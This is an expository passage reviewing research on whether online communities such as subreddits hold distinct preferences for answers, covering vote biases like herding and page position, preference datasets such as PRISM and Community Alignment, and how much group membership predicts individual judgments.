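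To find features without choosing them in advance, the researchers first converted each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs this difference from a few features. It had 32 features in total but could use only about four for any one pair. This limit makes each feature more likely to capture a single recognisable contrast, such as bullet points versus paragraphs.

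The features start out as numbers without names. A language model read five pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a description of the contrast. Another model applied the description to 300 new pairs, and Movva and colleagues kept the feature only if the results matched its actual values. Finally, they estimated the feature's effect on people's choices with the formula

P(A beats B) = σ(a + b·z + c·L)

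Here σ is the logistic function, z is how much more of the feature A has than B, and L is the difference in their lengths. A positive b means people tend to choose the response with more of the feature when the lengths are equal. The features accounted for about two thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing.

Each dataset produced its own list of features. To compare five of the datasets on the same features, Movva and colleagues gave a language model 10,000 pairs of responses from each and had it mark which response in a pair showed each feature more. Two preferences were widely shared. People favoured direct answers with specific details, and they favoured structured formatting, such as headings and lists, over plain paragraphs.

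Other preferences conflicted across communities. Responses that made a flippant joke instead of giving advice were more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against it. The conflict over refusals was sharper. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, while complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF.

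The conflict over jokes is easy to exaggerate, because Reddit's voters favor jokes only slightly. In the separate analysis of Reddit, a witty one-liner raised a comment's chance of winning by 3 points, and a curt, dismissive quip lowered it by 3. Concise, direct advice raised it by 31 points.

It is also hard to tell how much of the conflict comes from the people, because the datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their judges. People on Reddit write jokes to amuse other readers, whereas a joke in HH-RLHF comes from a chatbot that may have misunderstood a serious question. On Chatbot Arena, the person who votes against a refusal is usually the one who made the request, and might vote differently when judging somebody else's request under Anthropic's instructions.

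In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, probably because the annotators disliked the change of subject. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. One person had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting clothes or buying them second-hand. Taken alone, the result could be mistaken for hostility to environmentalism, but three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

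The responses shown to annotators also limit which preferences a dataset can reveal. If both responses to every prompt take a secular view, annotators' choices can't show whether they prefer a religious one. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions but compared different kinds of responses. In PRISM, the responses came from 21 different models and differed mostly in tone and in whether they engaged with the topic. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt with instructions to express diverse values, so they differed more in content. Two identical groups of people could therefore appear to care about different things if each group annotated a different dataset.

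### Questions written to bring out contrast

In *STEER-BENCH*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) compared communities on the same topics. They chose 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree, or r/atheism and r/Christianity, across 19 subject areas. Using posts and comments from 2024, they looked for topics that both subreddits in a pair discussed at length. For each topic, they gave GPT-4o comments sampled from both subreddits, which they labelled only r/A and r/B so that the model could not rely on information about them from its training.

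GPT-4o then wrote questions to bring out contrasting views, along with the answer each community would give. Chen and colleagues call these answers silver labels because they come from a model rather than an expert. They discarded questions that the comments didn't clearly answer, which left about 5,500 multiple-choice questions.

Four people familiar with Reddit checked a sample. They agreed well with one another and with GPT-4o, and the kappa between their combined answers and the silver labels was 0.815. This is good evidence that the communities express recognisably different views on these topics.

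STEER-BENCH cannot show how common such differences are, because GPT-4o was instructed to find them. A researcher who asked for questions on which r/Parenting and r/Childfree agree could presumably collect thousands too. The benchmark also relies on what people wrote and doesn't use votes to determine which view members favoured, so a few prolific commenters could make a community look more united, or more extreme, than its voters are.

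Chen and colleagues built the benchmark to test whether language models could answer as a given community would. Human experts matched the silver labels 81 per cent of the time, and the best of the 13 models tested reached about 65 per cent. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. CommunityBench, a 2026 benchmark, also tests how well models match different communities' preferences.

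The differences between subject areas may persist even as the scores change. The models did best on diet and religion and worst on music and technology. Chen and colleagues suggest that communities such as r/vegan have explicit positions for a model to follow, while the preferences that divide music fans are harder to put into words. If they are right, differences between communities are easiest to document where members can state and defend a position. Those disagreements are also the most likely to involve a factual error by one side.

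### An experiment that would show reversals

Researchers would have to show members of two communities the same post with the same two answers, and record each person's choice, to observe a ranking reversal. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) analysed MultiPref, a dataset of this form, although its groups are not online communities. For each pair of chatbot answers, MultiPref contains two judgments from experts, two from non-experts and one from GPT-4 Turbo.

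Findeis and colleagues measured how strongly each set of judgments favours a given trait, on a scale from −1 to 1. For wordier answers, the two expert sets scored 0.30 and 0.32, the two non-expert sets both scored 0.37, and GPT-4 Turbo's scored 0.38. The scores for structured formatting and formal language were also all positive, and the experts' were again slightly lower. Everyone judged the same pairs, so different prompts or responses cannot explain the gap. The groups favoured the same traits to different degrees, although these averages could conceal reversals on individual pairs.

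Applying this design to r/askliberal and r/Conservative would require answers from both forums, so that each community also judged answers its own members would not have written. The judges should not see the scores, who wrote each answer or which forum it came from, and the answers should appear in random order. Each post should state anything both groups need to know, such as the writer's country. Researchers would also have to choose posts at random from topics that both forums discuss, because posts chosen for contrast would make reversals look more common than they are. Images reposted in several subreddits provide a rougher version of this test, with real votes but less control.

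The number of judges also matters. Suppose that 60 per cent of one community prefers A and 60 per cent of the other prefers B. With 100 judges from each, both samples would match their community's majority about 95 per cent of the time. If the majorities were only 52 per cent, both would match less than half the time.

Even communities with identical preferences will have opposite majorities on some pairs of responses. When both are evenly divided about a pair, chance puts their majorities on opposite sides about half the time. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by splitting the judges from a single community into two random groups and counting the pairs on which those groups disagree. If r/askliberal and r/Conservative had opposite majorities on 30 per cent of pairs, and two equally large random groups from r/askliberal did so on 25 per cent, most of the opposite majorities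 between the forums would be due to chance.

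## Whether votes record what members prefer

The second step of the subjectivist's argument is that a community's votes record its preferences. Reddit's guidance, however, tells members to upvote whatever contributes to the discussion, and not to downvote a comment merely because they dislike it. Members don't have to follow this, and many say they vote to show agreement. In *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, Lu (2026) showed 180 people some advice to a parent about a family conflict and asked those who voted on it what their votes meant. An upvote could mean that they agreed with the advice, liked it, found it valuable, wanted to see more like it, or wanted to make it more visible. Lu concluded that an upvote has several meanings, some of which Reddit's creators did not intend.

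If one forum's members follow the guidance and another's vote for what they agree with, a well-argued but unwelcome answer will do better in the first forum, even if both groups dislike it equally.

Other influences on votes are unrelated to what the voter means by the vote. Suppose answers A and B both appear in two forums. Each influence below could make the forums look different when their members have the same preferences, or alike when their members' preferences differ.

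| Influence | How it could create a false difference | How it could hide a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Time of posting | A arrives first in one forum and B in the other | A arrives first in both and collects most of the votes |
| Position on the page | A sits at the top in one forum and B in the other | Readers of both stop before they reach the answer that would divide them |
| Earlier votes | The first few voters happen to favour A in one forum and B in the other, and later voters follow | The first few voters happen to favour A in both, and later voters follow |
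| Author's standing | A respected member wrote A in one forum and B in the other | The same well-known person wrote A in both |
| Moderators' removals | Moderators delete jokes in only one forum, though readers of both enjoy them | Moderators of both delete the answers that readers would disagree about |
| Who joins and votes | Passing visitors outvote the members of one forum | The same visitors outvote the members of both |

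### Position on the page

Stanford's rule that the preferred comment must be the later one depends on the earlier comment having had more readers. Reddit's page layout makes this doubtful. Glenski and Weninger (2016) explain in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that Reddit ranks comments by score and shows only the top 200 by default, though popular posts often get thousands. A later comment that gets a few quick votes can overtake an earlier one and stay above it all day, so more people may read the later one.

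Suppose the 10:00 comment, with 100 votes, reached the top of the page, where 2,000 people read it and 5 per cent voted for it. Only 500 people scrolled down to the 9:00 comment, with 40 votes, but 8 per cent of them voted for it. The pair satisfies the timing rule, yet the comment marked as preferred is the one readers liked less.

Nobody outside Reddit can say how often this happens, because the site does not publish when people vote or what they saw. But a head start is often short. Tausczik and Cupani found that 48 per cent of comments in software and data science subreddits came within an hour of the post (*How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, 2020).

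An experiment by Lerman and Hogg, which Glenski and Weninger describe, supports the concern that a post's position affects its ratings. People rated posts arranged in different orders. Random order gave the least biased ratings. When the most popular posts came first, small early differences grew and the results became highly inconsistent.

Many posts fail because hardly anyone looks at them. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) cites an estimate that more than half of the links on Reddit get at most one upvote. According to *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), Reddit's users overlooked 52 per cent of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. If a video succeeds in one subreddit and fails in another after a single attempt in each, luck is a reasonable first explanation.

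### Planting a vote

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested whether people follow earlier votes by casting votes themselves. MIT News reported in 2013 that they had randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on an unnamed site that resembled Reddit. A planted upvote made further upvotes 32 per cent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average. After a planted downvote, other readers corrected the rating.

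Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls the result path dependence, meaning that the final rating depends partly on early events. The upward effect varied by topic, so forums on different subjects may exaggerate early leads to different degrees. The effect came partly from higher turnout and partly from changes of opinion. Where a planted vote changed readers' opinions, their own votes accurately recorded preferences they would not otherwise have had.

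Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, their program picked a new post and a new comment and gave each an upvote, a downvote or nothing, sometimes after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the scores, and the researchers subtracted their own votes. An upvote raised posts' final scores by 11 per cent on average, and a downvote lowered them by 5 per cent. For comments, an upvote had no significant effect on the average score, though some other statistical tests detected a shift. A downvote cut comments' scores by 37 per cent.

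For comments, Muchnik and colleagues found that planted upvotes led others to upvote but planted downvotes did not lead others to downvote, while Glenski and Weninger found a large effect only from downvotes. The sites' layouts may explain the difference. According to Glenski and Weninger, the unnamed site that Muchnik and colleagues studied ordered comments by time alone, so a planted vote could influence readers only by changing the score they saw. On Reddit, a downvote can also push a new comment down the page, out of sight of people who might have offset the downvote with upvotes.

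Voters tend to follow earlier votes, which is called herding, so even a reversal with thousands of votes on each side can be an accident. Suppose two communities have identical, evenly divided tastes, and in each the answer that gets ahead in the first few votes stays ahead. They may finish with opposite winners by wide margins. Tausczik and Cupani describe two experiments in which Salganik and colleagues found something like this in an online music market. When people could see which songs others had downloaded, the hits varied more from one trial to the next.

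An average boost of 25 per cent will not usually change which comment scores higher when readers like one twice as much as the other. It matters most for close pairs, which a twofold margin like ComPRed's should mostly exclude. The margin protects less against the effect of position, because a comment at the top of the page can have many times as many readers as one further down.

### Subreddits that hide their scores

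Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide each new comment's score for up to a day. Comparing subreddits that hide scores with those that don't seems like a good way to measure herding. Tausczik and Cupani found that 34 of 226 software and data science subreddits hid scores, half of them for an hour or less. They matched these with 34 similar subreddits that showed scores.

Posts in the subreddits that hid scores were more likely to receive a reply (80 per cent did, against 71 per cent in the others). They also attracted more replies with links (1.07 on average against 0.92), but fewer blocks of computer code (0.14 against 0.24), which take more effort to write. Tausczik and Cupani suggest that visible scores discourage people from joining in but reward those who make an effort.

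They had also expected hidden scores to draw attention away from early comments and so produce longer exchanges with more agreement and disagreement, but they found little or no evidence of this. This result is weak evidence against herding, because they measured what people wrote and not which comments scored highest. Readers could also still see the ranking by sorting comments by score.

One of their measures depends on votes. They counted a reply as poor if moderators had deleted it or its score was zero or below, and they found more poor replies per post where scores were hidden (0.16 against 0.10). The replies may have been worse, or readers may have downvoted more freely when they couldn't see the scores. A better test of herding would hide scores in randomly chosen threads of the same subreddit and check whether different kinds of comments scored highest.

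Hiding scores can also make communities seem to have different preferences when they don't. If programmers in one subreddit write less code because nobody can see their scores, members will have fewer chances to upvote code, even if they value it as much as members of other subreddits do.

### The same image in 867 communities

Images that people post repeatedly come closest to a natural experiment. In *What's in a name?*, Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013) collected 132,307 submissions of 16,736 images, about eight per image, across 867 subreddits. One picture of a bear and Abraham Lincoln was submitted 25 times. Four of those submissions had some version of the title "'Merica!", and only the second of the four succeeded.

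Their model separates the influences in stages. It first divides each submission's score by the average for that subreddit at that hour. A score of 300 where 100 is normal and a score of 30 where 10 is normal both become 3, which removes the advantage of posting in a large subreddit or at a good time. The model then predicts this adjusted score, A, from the image and its history:

predicted A = β + φ · exp(−R)

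Here β is the image's lasting appeal, φ is the extra appeal it has when new, and R is a penalty for repetition. R is zero for the first submission. Each earlier submission adds its adjusted score to R, multiplied by a weight for its subreddit and divided by the number of days since. Repeats in the same subreddit have a separate weight. If β is 1 and φ is 2, the image should score 3 times the average at first, about 1.7 times when R reaches 1, and eventually no more than the average.

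Finally, a second model is trained to predict the first model's errors from features of the title, including its words, grammar, length and originality.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the models on randomly chosen submissions left out of the training. A simple version, in which every image fades at a fixed rate wherever it appears, explained 5 per cent of the variation in adjusted scores. Letting the rate depend on the subreddit raised this to 35 per cent, and the full formula reached 53 per cent. Adding the titles raised it to 62 per cent, though titles alone explained only 8 per cent.

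Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that good content "speaks for itself" and that the choice of community also plays a major role. Their model can't show whether communities have different tastes in images, because it gives each image the same β in every subreddit. The figures for subreddits measure how much an earlier appearance there reduces an image's later success, so the jump from 5 to 35 per cent mostly shows that it matters where people have already seen an image. An image that has done well in a large subreddit such as r/pics tends to fail in a smaller one afterwards, because many of the smaller one's members have already seen it.

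Reposting alone can make two communities rank the same images in opposite orders. Suppose one image is posted to r/pics and then to r/funny, while an equally good image is posted to r/funny and then to r/pics. Each may outscore the other in the community where it was new, even if the two communities have identical tastes.

Some of the 38 per cent that the models left unexplained may be differences in taste, but some of it is luck. The obvious next step is to add a term for how much each community likes each image. Eight submissions per image are too few to estimate that term well, though researchers could group similar subreddits.

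The titles offer somewhat better evidence that communities reward different things. The effects of different parts of speech varied between subreddits. In r/atheism, for example, pronouns and adverbs were associated with poor results. In a live test, Lakkaraju and colleagues posted 85 images twice, once with a title their model rated highly and once with a title it rated poorly. The posts with good titles earned 10,959 points in total and the others 3,438. However, the two copies of each image went to different communities, so the titles may not account for the whole difference.

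Images are a poor substitute for written answers. People can judge a picture in a second, and it is seldom true or false. An answer takes time to read and belongs to a question, so moving it to another forum means moving the question too. Repetition has a large effect in this model but hardly affects a newly written answer. As with images, though, the same answer can succeed in one forum and fail in another for reasons unrelated to taste.

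### Posts and comments

The main analysis in *The Language of Approval* is the largest attempt to separate the effect of language from these other influences. It started from 11 million posts in 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. The researchers counted a post as highly upvoted if its score was in the top quarter for its subreddit that month, and compared it with posts from the bottom half in the same subreddit on the same day. The comparison used about 813,000 posts in all.

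The researchers first estimated each post's chance of success without looking at its language, using factors such as the author's earlier scores, posting frequency and account age. They then compared posts with similar chances, also allowing for the day and hour. Each result is an odds ratio, the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds of a high score. For a post with a 25 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 3, an odds ratio of 1.43 raises the chance to about 32 per cent.

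| Feature | Odds ratio | Chance of a high score, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Broad prompt for discussion, as opposed to a narrow request for help | 1.43 | 32.3% |
| Readability | 1.40 | 31.8% |
| Words of agreement, such as "OK" | 1.02 | 25.4% |
| General informality | 0.98 | 24.6% |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | 24.1% |
| Account less than 90 days old | 0.94 | 23.9% |
| Share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 | 19.1% |

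Apart from the age of the account, each ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between posts.

*The Language of Approval* calls these effects causal, on the assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both a post's language and its score. That is a lot to assume, because people with something interesting to say may also write more clearly, and the analysis ignored pictures and videos. The researchers calculate that a hidden factor would have to be implausibly strong to eliminate the main effects. It would need a strength above 0.15 on their scale, but the strongest factor they measured reached about 0.12, so the margin isn't large.

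The results are also averages over 100 subreddits. If members of half the subreddits like a feature and members of the other half dislike it, its odds ratio could be 1, so readers can learn little from the table about whether preferences reverse between subreddits.

The penalty for informality seems to contradict Movva and colleagues' finding that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes. The results may differ partly because *The Language of Approval* studied posts, while Movva and colleagues' Reddit data consist of comments. People scrolling past a post need a reason to stop and read it, and a clear topic probably helps. People reading a comment have already chosen the conversation and may welcome a joke. Paired comments also come from the same post, so they have roughly the same subject, whereas two posts from the same day may have nothing in common.

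The two studies also measured different things. *The Language of Approval* counted informal words, then subtracted what narrower categories, such as words of agreement, could account for. A good joke may contain none of the remaining informal words. Both effects are small. The evidence from comments is more relevant for predicting which of two answers a forum will upvote.

Members of the same subreddits could also pay to give a post an award, and awards followed a different pattern from votes. Adverbs such as "really" slightly raised the odds of a high score but slightly lowered the odds of an award, and a cheerful tone raised only the odds of an award. People who pay for awards may have different tastes from ordinary voters, or the same people may use awards and votes for different purposes.

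### Authors, moderators and visitors

Posts from new accounts had 6 per cent lower odds of a high score, even after the researchers controlled for language and the author's record. Readers usually have to open a profile to see an account's age, so the gap may reflect something about newcomers' posts that the researchers did not account for.

A similar doubt applies to the finding that people who talk to political opponents are less popular in their own communities. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (Efstratiou, 2024) examined members of r/The_Donald, r/Conservative, r/SandersForPresident and r/ChapoTrapHouse, which ranged from the far right to the far left. Some of them also took part in r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Efstratiou matched these participants with other members of the same home community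 who had been about as active in political subreddits.

In their home communities, the participants averaged fewer net upvotes per comment than non-participants. The gap ranged from 2.5 per cent in r/Conservative to 19.2 per cent in r/SandersForPresident, largely because of a few very popular comments by non-participants. With geometric means, which such comments affect less, the gap ranges from 1.8 to 7.2 per cent. In r/Conservative, some tests could not distinguish the gap from chance.

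Voters may have been reacting to the comments rather than to who wrote them. Participants generally wrote less hostile and less confident comments, and other members may have preferred more hostile and confident ones, in which case the votes recorded their preferences correctly. Efstratiou does not claim to know the cause, and the data do not include deleted comments. Posting the same comments under different usernames would separate the effect of the author's standing from that of the writing. The gap is in the same direction in all four communities, so it is more likely to make them look alike than to create false differences between left and right.

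Moderators affect the record by deciding what people can vote on. Suppose readers of r/AskHistorians and r/History would both upvote a good joke about the fall of Rome, but r/AskHistorians' moderators delete it. A model that learns from the surviving comments will associate r/AskHistorians with serious answers, even though its readers never voted against the joke. Spangher and colleagues treat moderators' removals and readers' votes as separate signals. ComPRed leaves out deleted comments, so moderators' choices can affect its pairs without being recorded in them.

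Voters and moderators may also want different things. Efstratiou cites interviews in which r/AskHistorians moderators said visitors mostly upvote comments that look attractive and suit their biases, while more accurate comments get fewer votes. If the moderators are right, votes on r/AskHistorians may make it look more like r/History than its rules and regular members would suggest.

Members of two forums can have different preferences simply because the forums attract different people. Hessel, Tan and Lee (2016), in *Science, AskScience, and BadScience*, examined 572 pairs of subreddits with related names and topics. Some pairs, such as r/war and r/antiwar, probably attract different people. Others began with a quarrel, as when users who disliked the rules of r/politics founded r/Politic. But parody subreddits such as r/badhistory generally share users with the subreddits they make fun of.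 If the same people upvote a sourced answer in r/history and a joke in r/badhistory, the votes differ because the forums have different purposes, even if their tastes stay the same.

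## Whether members of a community agree with one another

Ana, from r/AskHistorians, prefers long answers with citations, but other members may not. ComPRed treats each subreddit as having a single set of preferences, so it cannot show how many members disagree with her. If members of a forum differ from one another almost as much as they differ from outsiders, "what r/AskHistorians prefers" is only an average of its members' preferences.

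That would weaken the case for making an answer right relative to a community. Relativism is attractive because it lets both sides of a dispute about taste be right. But if a forum's majority sets its standard and 40 per cent of members prefer the other answer, those members are wrong by their own community's standard because they are outnumbered. Using each person's own standard would avoid this, as it did when Ana belonged to several communities, but communities would then have no role in the theory.

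### Opposite majorities, divided members

Suppose that 60 per cent of one community and 40 per cent of an equally large one prefer answer A to answer B. The majorities prefer opposite answers, and with thousands of members in each community, that is not due to chance. Still, knowing which community someone belongs to helps little in predicting which answer they chose.

To see how little, count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0. Half of all members chose A, so the overall average is 0.5 and every individual is 0.5 away from it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.5², or 0.25. The two communities' averages are 0.6 and 0.4, each 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between communities is 0.1², or 0.01. The other 0.24 lies within them. Therefore

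share explained by membership = 0.01 / 0.25 = 4 per cent

Larger majorities change the picture quickly:

| Members preferring A in each community | Variance explained by membership | Chance that two members of the same community disagree | Chance that members of different communities disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 48% | 52% |
| 75% and 25% | 25% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 90% and 10% | 64% | 18% | 82% |

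Even the 4 per cent case matters to anyone who has to pick one answer for each forum, though it matters much less to someone advising a single member. Showing A to the first forum and B to the second satisfies 60 per cent of members, while showing both forums the same answer satisfies 50 per cent.

Some of the variance within a community may come from members whose own preferences waver rather than from stable disagreement between members. Researchers can separate the two only if they have several choices from each person, which Reddit's public scores don't provide.

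### Estimating a split from net scores

In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) tried to infer the divisions within communities from Reddit's scores. Their benchmark has 12,149 items from 6,919 communities, an average of fewer than two per community. Each item contains a post, about four of its comments, and an estimate of how the community's support divides among those comments.

The obstacle is that a comment's net score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 and 95. Reddit does publish the share of votes on the *post* that are upvotes, and Lin and Wei use this ratio, r, to infer the votes on each comment. If a comment with net score s had the same ratio as its post, then

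upvotes = r · s / (2r − 1)

If a post has a ratio of 0.9 and four comments that score 80, 40, 24 and 16, the formula gives the comments 90, 45, 27 and 18 upvotes, or 50, 25, 15 and 10 per cent of the total. Lin and Wei also add imaginary votes to every comment, split in the post's ratio, so that a few real votes cannot produce an extreme estimate. Adding ten to each comment lowers the top comment's share to 46 per cent and raises the bottom one's to 12.5 per cent.

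This is a reasonable way to use limited data, but it cannot recover the split between upvotes and downvotes from the net score. Two comments on the same post with the same score get the same estimate, even if one received five upvotes and no downvotes and the other received many of both.

Lin and Wei summarise the division within each item by its entropy:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is each comment's share. Entropy is 0 if one comment has all the support and 2 bits if four comments share it equally. The average in CommunityBench is 1.54, which is close to the entropy of a split of 60, 20, 15 and 5 per cent. Taken at face value, a typical community has a favourite answer and a large minority who prefer something else.

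A comment's share of upvotes doesn't show what share of people prefer it, because Redditors can upvote as many comments as they like. Suppose 100 readers all prefer A to B but think both deserve an upvote. Each comment gets 100 votes, and the estimated split is 50–50. The estimate would be the same if the readers were completely divided, with 50 upvoting only A and 50 upvoting only B. The selection of comments also matters, because Lin and Wei deliberately chose ones that differed in popularity and emotional tone.

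Lin and Wei tested 17 language models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4, which newer models have since overtaken. The best of them picked a community's favourite comment 40 per cent of the time. In another task, the models had to identify which community had produced a given set of vote shares. GPT-4o kept 92 per cent of its accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the shares and left only the text, so its accuracy came mostly from recognising what the community talks about rather than from the pattern of votes.

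### Asking members directly

For *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about 2,151 subreddits. The survey covered nine values, including the quality of content, the diversity of members, safety from harassment, and members' say in moderators' decisions. Respondents described how their subreddit currently stood on each value, said whether they wanted more or less of it, and ranked the nine by importance. Weld and colleagues compared only subreddits with at least 15 responses.

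Values varied substantially between and within communities. Members of subreddits for particular groups of people, such as r/teenagers, rated the importance of inclusion 1.21 points higher on an eight-point scale than members of subreddits for sharing pictures and videos did. Within communities, members disagreed most about safety, 47.4 per cent more than about the other values. Part of this disagreement is about what happens in the subreddit. Members who attract abuse see more of it than members who don't, so two members could want the same thing and still give different answers.

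Weld and colleagues studied real online communities, which few of the other surveys do, but they asked about general values. Two people who both rank quality first may still disagree about whether Ana's long answer or Ben's lively paragraph is higher quality.

### Following individuals through their choices

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. The dataset links each participant to their choices between responses.

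Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a model's answers, from 0 to 100. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged between 86 and 89 with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed much less about whether a model should reflect their own values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. Many people thought this was important, and many did not.

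Participants wrote their own prompts, and only one person rated the responses to each, so differences in the ratings may come from the topics or the responses rather than the people. Knowing participants' backgrounds doesn't identify the source of the differences either, because people of varied backgrounds wrote prompts on every topic.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, dealt with this problem by showing many people the same responses. They ran a survey and built a separate dataset, Community Alignment. In the survey, 15,000 people (3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. Most of the prompts came with responses at opposite ends of one of two scales that political scientists use to compare national cultures. One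 scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression. Participants could also choose a balanced response or a model's default answer.

People within each country differed widely, but the distributions for the five countries were similar. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had developed the two scales because they explained differences between countries in the World Values Survey, but here the scales explained none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts covered everyday matters such as wedding toasts, which do not divide countries the way questions about God and abortion do.

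However, the survey probably exaggerates how much individuals differ. The main analysis leaves out default answers, which Americans chose 61 per cent of the time, so an average American's position on each scale is based on about three choices. People with identical tastes who wavered between the options would also be scattered across the chart.

The share of people who chose the default answer ranged from 35 per cent in India to 61 per cent in the United States. But a person's country explains only about 3 per cent of the variance in whether they chose it, by the same calculation as for the two communities.

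Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of its prompts, so researchers can directly observe disagreement about a particular answer, provided the responses differ in ways people disagree about. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, an average of 15 per cent of the sets included one that leaned traditional, compared with 60 per cent when they asked the model for four responses reflecting diverse values.

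Movva and colleagues used the dataset to measure how far individuals depart from the average. Their formula for predicting choices gives each feature of a response a weight, which they let vary between annotators. The weights varied most for whether a response used paragraphs or bullet points, with a standard deviation of 0.42, almost twice that of the next most divisive feature. Most annotators preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs.

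Using each annotator's own weight for the feature that divided annotators most improved predictions only slightly. After learning from 16 of a person's conversations, the model became up to 1.1 per cent better at ranking the chosen response above the rejected one. This is a conservative test because the model used average weights for every other feature. Movva and colleagues note that less transparent methods may gain more.

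### From the group to the person

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what individuals do from what their group does on average. For example, even if white annotators are more likely than others to label African-American English as toxic, a particular white annotator may not do so.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing people's demographic groups helps predict their individual judgments. They used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans on whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator. A second version added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and a third used the same design but assigned people to groups at random. For women's judgments, the three versions scored 62.23, 62.25 and 62.41 out of 100. No difference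 for any group was statistically significant, and the random version had the highest average score for most groups.

However, all three versions had already learned from each annotator's own judgments. The experiment shows that group information adds no detectable benefit when those judgments are available, but it might still be useful when they are not.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 judgments of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive texts were. Giving the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but giving it an ID number for the annotator improved them much more. The demographic details helped mainly with people whose combination of details was unique, so the model was using the details to identify individuals. They barely helped with annotators who were not in the training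 data.

In a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein, however, demographic details improved predictions and identifying numbers made them worse. How much group information helps therefore seems to depend on the dataset and the model's design.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten datasets of subjective judgments, such as whether a text was toxic, polite or ironic. What researchers knew about the annotators explained between 0.5 and 10.6 per cent of the variance in these judgments. Differences between the texts explained much more, but about 25 to 70 per cent of the variance remained unexplained.

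These figures understate the role of groups in one respect, because the variance includes differences between texts. An annotator's age, for example, would not be expected to explain why a death threat sounds more toxic than a recipe. Excluding those differences, Hu and Collier's figures imply that annotators' characteristics explain between 1 and 15 per cent of the variation in how people rate the same text. The 4 per cent in the example of the two communities is well within this range.

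Group differences are sometimes larger. In a survey of the 2012 American presidential election, personal characteristics explained 72 per cent of the variance in votes. Membership in one of two equally large communities would explain as much only if about 92 per cent of one community chose one option and about 92 per cent of the other chose the alternative. But the survey's characteristics included political attitudes and behaviour, which are much more closely related to votes than age or gender is to judgments of politeness.

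The same point limits what these studies can show about subreddits. Unlike their age, people choose whether to join r/Conservative, and they can leave if they dislike what others upvote there. Membership of a political forum should therefore predict political preferences better than demographics do, perhaps nearly as well as attitudes predict votes. Membership of r/AskHistorians may predict only opinions about citations. Nobody has measured this by having identified members of two subreddits judge the same answers, so membership could explain well over 15 per cent of the variance on some questions and close to none on others.

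### Why the community may still be a useful unit

Lin and Wei defend modelling preferences by community as a "middle ground" between one standard for everyone and a separate model for each person. Individual data are sparse and individual models are expensive, whereas a forum pools the votes of thousands. They also claim that members of a group have highly consistent values, which is harder to reconcile with the divided votes in their own benchmark. But their defence doesn't depend on this claim, because an average can be a good starting point even when individuals differ widely from it.

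Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of r/AskHistorians members prefer the longer of two answers. The best available prediction for a new member is then a 60 per cent chance of preferring the longer one. A forecaster might treat the forum's average as equivalent to ten past choices, six for long answers and four for short ones. If the new member then chooses the short answer eight times out of ten, the combined record is eight long choices out of 20, and the prediction falls to 40 per cent. The community average matters less with each choice the person makes. This fits the finding that groups add little once a model has a person's own record, and Orlikowski and Röttger's team also allow that group attributes can serve as a starting estimate.

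Lin and Wei also report that training a model on community preferences improved its predictions of individuals' answers to social surveys. The trained model did better than a model given a description of the person's demographics in its prompt. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the first had received extra training. To show that the communities made the difference, Lin and Wei would need to train another model on the same comments with the community labels shuffled, as the toxicity study did with its groups.

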